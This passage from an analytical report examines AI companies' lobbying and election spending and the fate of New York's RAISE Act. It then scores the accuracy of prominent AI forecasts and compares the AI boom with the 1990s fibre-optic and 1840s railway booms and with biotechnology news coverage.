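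Spending on AI lobbying has also risen. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). That equals about 22 minutes of Meta's capital expenditure, if its total for the year is $140 billion.

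Anthropic, which backs some stricter AI rules, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* ("AI giants pour out money on lobbying"). These figures don't support a claim made to POGO by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants stronger AI safeguards, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Disclosure forms list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so nobody can divide the total into money for and against regulation.

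Congress has passed little regulation of AI, apart from narrow measures such as a 2025 law against intimate deepfakes. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their data show only who lobbied and can't establish whether Congress would have done more without the lobbying. A closely divided Congress also fails to pass laws on many other subjects, including some that few companies lobby about.

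### Election spending

In the November 2026 elections, AI companies and their leaders spent heavily for the first time on both sides of the argument over regulation. Most of the money went through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

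The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules instead of state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Amodei gave $1 million to its main opponent, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

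Other totals measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, but that includes money the groups had not spent and donations to groups that don't disclose their donors. The often-quoted $250 million combines AI with cryptocurrency, which accounted for about $170 million, as White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

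These are some of the races with the most AI money or with groups on opposing sides. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Groups for lighter rules | Groups for stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
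| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26m for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.86m for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina 1st District | $0.51m for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $0.61m against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $0.60m against Gabe Evans (R), $0.98m for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |

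Nearly 30% of the $79 million went into the New York primary. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to defeat Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost, even though his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). If Leading the Future wanted to fill the seat with someone friendly to the industry, its spending achieved very little.

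In South Carolina, Annie Andrews turned the industry's support for her opponent, Graham, into a line of attack by nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side's super PACs lost. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Texas that day, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost even without any AI money. A high success rate isn't evidence of influence either. White points out that super PACs often give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and makes the donors look powerful.

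That appearance of power matters because a legislator who fears an expensive campaign may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar. Election records can't show how often this happens. The 2026 results probably weakened the threat. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports, and Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions usually decide policy on issues the public pays little attention to, but by late 2026 many voters were paying attention, at least to data centres.

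### Hearings, summits and advisory bodies

Invitations cost companies almost nothing, and officials decide who gets them. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board. Thirteen ran companies, including Altman, Amodei, Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai. The others included researchers, civil rights leaders and elected officials. The board advised on protecting infrastructure such as power grids and airports, which private companies largely own, so a majority of executives was easier to justify there than on a body that sets rules for AI developers. The board ended in January 2025, when the Trump administration closed the department's advisory committees.

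The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Public records list who attended but give only a brief subject, so they don't show whose arguments the officials accepted. Still, one meeting with academics in a year seems very little for a law that depends on technical judgements.

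Summits have drawn the same complaint. Before Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations, including the British trade union federation, signed a letter saying the event shut out the people AI would affect most. Mulgan thinks the AI Safety Institute, launched there to test models, does important work but covers only a tiny fraction of the risks. On this view, companies gain when governments study the dangers of future models instead of passing laws.

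However, prominent people who are invited to testify do not always get the policies they propose. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Senator John Kennedy even asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Congress never created the agency, and two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

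### What happened to New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act is a useful test of companies' influence because the legislature passed one version and companies had six months to fight it before the governor signed another. Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes proposed it to make the developers of the most powerful models plan for "critical harm", such as an AI system helping to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people.

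| | Bill that passed in June 2025 | Law after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that spent over $100m on computing to train the most powerful models | Developers of such models with over $500m in annual revenue |
| Written safety plans | Required | Required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
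| Maximum fine, first violation | $10m | $1m |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30m | $3m |
| New state oversight office | No | Yes |

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, told legislators in June 2025 that the bill was unworkable. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought it was too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz wanted a single federal standard.

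In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill with wording from California's SB 53, and she signed it after legislators agreed to a compromise. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the result but still asked for a federal law.

Companies that wanted no state law lost, but those that wanted a milder one got most of what they asked for. The final law dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the largest fines by 90%. But it kept the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and added an oversight office. The revenue threshold also gave smaller companies some protection.

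Lobbying may not explain every change, because Hochul had other reasons to compromise. Matching California would make the law easier to follow, and Trump had just signed an order intended to stop states from regulating AI. Records of her private discussions with companies and legislators would help show which reason mattered most. Without them, the two versions of the text show only that the law moved closer to what the companies wanted.

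In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue AI developers whose models caused catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, while Elon Musk had supported it. Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice, and in 2025 he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of the state's own rules. It got part of this, because the state may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard.

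### Is this regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* means rules come to serve the firms they regulate. Companies might keep rules weak for everyone, or large companies might obtain rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

The New York and California laws give little support to the second possibility, because they exempt small developers. A licensing agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023 would fit it better. So might limits on open-weight models, which would hurt companies that build products on free models and help those that sell access to closed ones. That could explain why Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about open models. But Anthropic also gives a safety reason for its position, and OpenAI signed the letter even though doing so seemed to go against its commercial interest.

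There is more evidence that companies weaken rules. Both state laws became milder after large companies objected, and the final versions mostly require practices that leading developers had already adopted voluntarily, such as publishing safety plans. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way that companies influence policy, and 13 named direct advocacy. These are the experts' opinions, and the study did not measure how much policy changed. Agenda-setting is harder to detect by comparing drafts, because it affects which proposals get drafted at all.

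Disagreement between companies makes it less likely that one industry position controls policy, but it does not rule out regulatory capture. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) argues that the two letters of July 2026 lead to the same future. In Scott's view, the first would spread AI throughout the economy, and the second would make frontier companies indispensable to writing their own rules. The second letter could have that effect, since governments would need the companies' help to measure how fast AI is advancing. That outcome is possible but not certain, because an international agreement could also give independent inspectors powers that the companies would dislike.

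Companies have also lost important fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws, which many technology firms and investors had wanted. Trump's order that December had a similar aim, but a president can't repeal state laws by order. New York enacted its version of the RAISE Act within days.

The strongest challenge to the idea that AI companies control the American government came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It did not let them return until 1 July. A company that controlled its regulator would be unlikely to lose its best products for weeks. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing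 in practice, although the administration says it requires no licence.

A government can be strict with companies and still depend on them for information. According to Mulgan, the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon, not from a government testing institute. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Officials who rely on such warnings need staff and access to test the models themselves, or they will have trouble telling a real danger from a self-interested complaint.

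## How accurate have prominent predictions about AI been?

When governments, investors and newspapers rely on a few people, they lose little if those people know more than everyone else, but a lot if those people all make the same mistake.

### When are a few voices enough?

The effective number of voices, which was about 4.7 for AI leaders in early 2026, helps to show the trade-off. Suppose each person's forecast typically misses the truth by an amount σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a listener averages the forecasts and weights each by its share of attention, the average typically misses by:

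Typical error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

| | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 voices | 0.46σ | 0.78σ |
| 100 voices | 0.10σ | 0.71σ |
| 4.7 voices, each twice as accurate | 0.23σ | 0.39σ |

The average of 100 ordinary forecasts is more accurate than the average of a handful from much better forecasters, provided the forecasters' errors are unrelated. When they share some of the same errors, adding more ordinary forecasts barely improves the average, and the smaller group is more accurate.

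AI's leaders probably share some errors, because they read and answer one another. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, calls their common view the "San Francisco consensus", after the city where most of its supporters work. The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed mathematically that people who learn from one another can still reach an accurate consensus if nobody is too influential, according to *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence*. The AI debate may not meet that condition, because three people get 75% of the attention given to AI leaders.

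Fame does not guarantee accuracy either. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In 2005 he reported that the experts did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change, and that those whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

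### How to score a forecast

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

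A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so researchers average the scores of many. If someone gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight happen, the average score is 0.16, where lower is better. Scoring penalizes exaggeration, so the average would have been 0.20 if the same person had claimed to be certain of all ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives an average of 0.081 on one set of questions for *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

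*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains that a good score requires both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration but no resolution.

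Most public predictions about AI lack a probability or a date, so nobody can score them this way. Even those with a date may be too vague to score. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that "by 2026 or 2027" AI will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". He gave two deadlines and no probability, and people could disagree about whether "almost all things" includes physical work such as plumbing.

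### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared AI forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, that AI experts had come closer but still expected too little, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

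| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
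| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd was already more bullish than most. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance by 2030 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A review finding that almost everyone underestimated AI supports that argument, but Todd also reports his own errors. For example, he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved in November 2026, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.86.

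Todd started with his own predictions and compared them with some well-known public forecasts and with predictions from a survey of AI researchers and a survey panel he belongs to. These predictions were not a random sample. He mostly checked best guesses against outcomes instead of scoring probabilities.

The timing also favoured his conclusion. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and by October a forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. For example, Todd expected leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $225 billion by the end of the year, a figure he thinks may have been too high. The timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could make underestimates look more common than they were.

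Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. They were roughly right about test scores. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a math test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on machine-learning research tasks, but expected slightly too much on one programming test and too little on tests of cybersecurity and computer use. Few of the forecasters were prominent, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They had joined through X and a newsletter, so they were probably unusually interested in AI.

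A different selection of predictions makes the record look much worse. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks the public predictions it considers loudest. Of the five it had settled by September, only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025.

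Five predictions are too few for a reliable success rate, and predictions that attract attention tend to be extreme. The two reviews also treat lateness differently. If a company leader predicts something for June and it happens in December, the Ledger counts a miss, while Todd considers the leader slightly too optimistic. The six-month delay may matter a great deal to an investor paying interest on a data centre, but it may not matter much to a government deciding whether to prepare for the technology at all.

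### Did experts and forecasters share the same error?

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. AI progressed faster than expected on all four questions about its test performance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong).

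Expertise helped, but both groups erred in the same direction. Averaging their probabilities would have given about 17%, which is less accurate than the specialists' forecast alone. Across all 38 questions settled so far, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

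A much larger study of about one million settled questions from four forecasting platforms had similarly mixed results. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)).

Groups of forecasters can also learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both at first underestimated AI's progress on tests. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. That difference may have since disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*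 (2026), the typical superforecaster in spring 2026 expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the typical expert did. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but a model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

Company leaders tend to expect AI progress too soon, while superforecasters have tended to expect it too late. In July 2025, Schmidt said the San Francisco consensus was about right but that its timescales should probably be one and a half to two times longer, which fits Todd's later rule of thumb. Someone who listened to both groups would have had a better chance of getting the date right than someone who only listened to more chief executives.

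### Four predictions about two questions

Individual predictions show more clearly what kind of claim tends to be right. In each of these two disputes, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, disagreed with an optimist.

| Speaker | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Wrong |
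| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | Right |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | AI-based "world class mathematicians" were likely to appear "in the next one year" | Right, or a few months early |
| Gary Marcus, replying to Schmidt | "Pure fantasy" | Wrong |

Musk made his prediction in an interview on X (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it was wrong, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million (Marcus, 2024, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Days later, Musk had still not replied (Marcus, 2024, *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*).

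By the end of 2025, AI could beat most people at competition maths but still failed at simple office tasks. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. Musk's prediction was clearly wrong, but its Brier score depends on what he meant by "probably". The score is 0.36 if he meant 60% and 0.81 if he meant 90%.

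Marcus (2025) labelled his forecast "high confidence", which is more useful than most pundits' wording but less precise than a numerical probability. The forecast was also fairly safe, since many AI optimists did not expect AGI that year either.

Schmidt made a riskier prediction. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Schmidt argued that progress would be faster because mathematics and programming use a more limited language than ordinary speech, and AI can practise them with more electricity, without needing data from the outside world.

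Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. By July 2026, when Schmidt's one-year deadline passed, Fortune (2026) was describing a rapidly growing list of solved problems. In August, Schneier's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) called the results stunning but said AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In November, a model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician guided the model, but few people would now call Schmidt's prediction a fantasy.

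Marcus was right about the broad claim, whether AI would be smarter than everyone at everything, but wrong about a narrower one on mathematics. An AI system can improve at mathematics through trial and error because a computer can check its answers. The broad claim also involves skills that are much harder to practise or test.

### Profits, jobs and harm

There is much more evidence on whether predictions about AI's abilities were accurate than on whether predictions about its economic and social effects were. Tests of ability give results within months, while changes in profits, jobs and harm take years to measure and have many causes besides AI.

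Forecasters have underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast pace, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

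Marcus predicted that profits from AI models would be "modest or nonexistent" in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money that year. So a sceptic could be right about profits while optimists underestimated sales. One year of losses doesn't show whether the investment will pay off, and Schmidt called the economics of large data centres "unproven" in the same interview where he predicted AI mathematicians.

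Schmidt was much less accurate about jobs. In April 2025 he said that within a year "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers", according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. That did not happen. By July 2025 he had narrowed the claim, saying that only junior programmers would go away. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expect large technology companies to keep hiring few people with a year's experience or less, and some name AI as a cause. This makes Schmidt's narrower claim more plausible, but it is still a forecast.

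Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still training radiologists five years later. Software can become very good at reading scans without replacing someone who also talks to patients, advises surgeons and takes responsibility for mistakes. Less famous forecasters have done better on jobs so far. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he finds that there hasn't been one.

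Forecasts of danger are the hardest to score. Epoch AI's group estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models during 2025:

| Risk | Median probability of a higher rating | Did OpenAI raise it? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Models acting on their own | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

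The group's average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and the ratings describe what a model might help someone do, not harm that has occurred. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, about three times the actual share. So even people worried about AI could underestimate a danger and overestimate how much the public would notice.

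Accuracy on short-term questions has not yet helped to identify who is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. Schmidt's success with mathematics is therefore a good reason to listen to him on that subject, but it gives little evidence of whether he is right about the risk of losing control of AI.

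## What do earlier booms and technology debates show?

Nobody yet knows how the AI boom will end, but researchers can compare what prominent people said in earlier booms and debates with what happened. Investors overbuilt American fibre-optic networks in the 1990s and British railways in the 1840s. News coverage of biotechnology and climate change shows what can go wrong when reporters rely on too few kinds of sources, or give the same space to experts who are not equally qualified.

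### "Doubling every 100 days"

In April 1998, the US Department of Commerce wrote that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It attributed the estimate to UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet *backbones*, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, spent years checking the figure and tracing its origin.

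In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the department's reference to a white paper by the software company Inktomi. The white paper credited Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003) gives a different footnote from the same government report, which cites a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. Neither reference was to a set of measurements.

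O'Dell and John Sidgmore, an executive at UUNET's parent company WorldCom, had mostly been describing the capacity of UUNET's own network. According to Odlyzko, Sidgmore said that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. The press and the public took the figure to mean traffic on the whole internet. At a 1998 conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing the mismatch.

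UUNET also measured capacity in an unusual way. In *Racing with an exponential*, a talk at Stanford University, O'Dell (2000) explained that the company multiplied each line's speed by its length. A line to a city twice as far away therefore counted as twice the capacity, even if it carried no more data.

Other prominent people repeated the claim about traffic. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* cites Reed Hundt, a former head of the American communications regulator, who wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, who ran the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved the country's fibre could not meet demand.

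Traffic really had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, but it then went back to roughly doubling each year. The two rates are very far apart:

Doubling every 100 days: 2^(365/100) = about 12.6 times as much traffic after a year

Doubling every year: 2 times as much

The middle column below is from *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). The last column applies the popular claim from the end of 1996.

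| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

After four years, the claim was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. The estimates are uncertain because most network companies kept their figures private, but no plausible error could explain a difference that large. Coffman and Odlyzko also calculated that if the fast growth had begun at the end of 1994, every American internet user would have needed about five million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

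### What the companies built

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American companies increased their miles of long-distance fibre fivefold. New equipment also let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand grew about fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

Demand grew so little because the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth in 1997, and the other uses were growing more slowly. Odlyzko's growth rates for that year, continued for four years, give the same answer:

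| Use | Share of bandwidth in 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years (total in 1997 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 1.73 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.60 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.99 |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 2,500-fold. Someone who believed the claim could have worried that a 500-fold increase in capacity was too small.

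Companies also overbuilt because they could raise money easily and few people expected equipment to improve so quickly. TaoSecurity repeats an estimate by Odlyzko, published in The Economist, that companies wasted $150 billion on networks in the US and $50 billion elsewhere. Global Crossing correctly assumed that traffic would double each year when it planned its first transatlantic cable, but it still went bankrupt, partly because competitors who expected much faster growth laid cables too.

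### Why didn't the engineers speak up?

Some people in the industry knew the claim was false. In 2010, Odlyzko asked members of the engineers' mailing list what they had thought at the time. Many newcomers had believed the claim, often because their own small networks were growing very fast. Experienced engineers at large networks had realised by the late 1990s that it couldn't be right, because they could see how much data UUNET exchanged with them and how much equipment the suppliers were delivering.

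They had several reasons to keep quiet. Managers at Genuity, a smaller rival, thought that if they reported slower growth, people would assume the company was losing market share. Other engineers did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful inside companies, because nobody looked closely at requests for more equipment when the internet was thought to be growing so fast.

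Even at AT&T, where Odlyzko worked, managers of the internet service were telling customers at the end of 2000 that internet traffic grew tenfold each year. They had not heard that two AT&T researchers had published an estimate that it was doubling. Many seemed disappointed when Odlyzko convinced them of the lower figure, even though it meant that AT&T, whose traffic was growing fourfold a year, was gaining market share instead of losing it.

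These recollections come from people who chose to reply a decade later, so they can't establish how many insiders knew the figure was false. But they do show that a false figure can keep circulating without a conspiracy, or even many liars, if the people who could correct it have little reason to.

### The railway boom of the 1840s

Britain's Railway Mania was far larger than the fibre boom relative to the economy. Parliament had to authorise each new line, and *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) uses the mileage it approved as a measure of speculation. Approved mileage rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 4,538 in 1846, then fell to 8 in 1850. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including the novelist Charlotte Brontë, whose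 £50 shares rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

Railway promoters hired "traffic takers" to forecast demand. Odlyzko quotes a contemporary's story about one who counted the sheep at a fair in Wiltshire in 1844. He assumed that as many sheep would travel every day of the year, then doubled or trebled the number to allow for "development". By this method, sheep alone would earn the railway's investors 15%. The story may be exaggerated, but people made a similar error about the internet when they treated a brief burst of growth as permanent.

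The boom had prominent critics, including The Times, the politician James Morrison and James Wilson, the founder of The Economist, so a lack of attention does not fully explain their failure to stop it. They mostly warned that building so quickly would strain the financial markets, because shareholders would have to keep paying instalments on their shares. When prices fell, investors could blame this temporary strain and keep paying. The greater problem was that the new lines would never attract enough traffic, but the few people who saw this had little effect. Odlyzko thinks the best-known warnings may even have increased investment.

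Britain had gone through a smaller railway boom in the 1830s, and Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, shows that it was wildly speculative but profitable. Critics in the 1840s were also easier to dismiss because investors could remember earlier sceptics who had been wrong. AI's critics have a similar problem, since many forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue have been too low. But underestimates of early demand are poor evidence that demand will keep up with everything companies are now building.

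There is less evidence that the press drove the boom. *The role of the media in a bubble* (Campbell, Turner and Walker, 2012) found that newspapers responded to the stock market, and that reports of recent events may have affected share prices. It found no sign that the tone of coverage, or the attention given to particular shares, made the boom worse or ended it. Newspapers mainly contributed factual information. This fits the evidence on AI shares, which fell further after reports about OpenAI's sales than after Sam Altman's remarks.

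Odlyzko (2016) argues that correct views about railways were so rare that central planners in the 1840s would probably have designed an even less efficient network than the market did.

The railways were still useful. Between 1850 and 1900, their traffic and revenue grew about tenfold while the length of track only tripled. This supports Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos's point about AI, that a technology can benefit society even after ruining many of its investors.

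### Thirty years of biotechnology coverage

In *Biotechnology and the American Media*, Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) analysed how The New York Times and Newsweek covered biotechnology from 1970 to 1999. Most of the coverage was positive, and it framed biotechnology mainly in terms of scientific progress and economic prospects. Scientists, companies and government officials featured most prominently. In the 1970s, journalists covered an argument over the safety of moving genes between species, but wider controversy returned only in the late 1990s, with the cloning of Dolly the sheep and disputes over genetically modified food.

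Controversy affected some areas of biotechnology more than others. *Mass media framing of biotechnology* (Marks et al., 2007) summarises earlier studies which found that coverage of agricultural biotechnology was positive at first but became more negative in the late 1990s. The few studies of medical biotechnology suggested that its coverage was more positive. Similarly, AI stories about healthcare are more positive than those about politics or entertainment.

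American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and much of the argument reached the news only after the crops were in the fields. It is hard to know whether earlier criticism would have changed anything. *The media and public opinion* (Eyck, 2005) reports that Nisbet and Lewenstein found that coverage both reflected and influenced policy decisions, and it is difficult to separate the two by counting articles.

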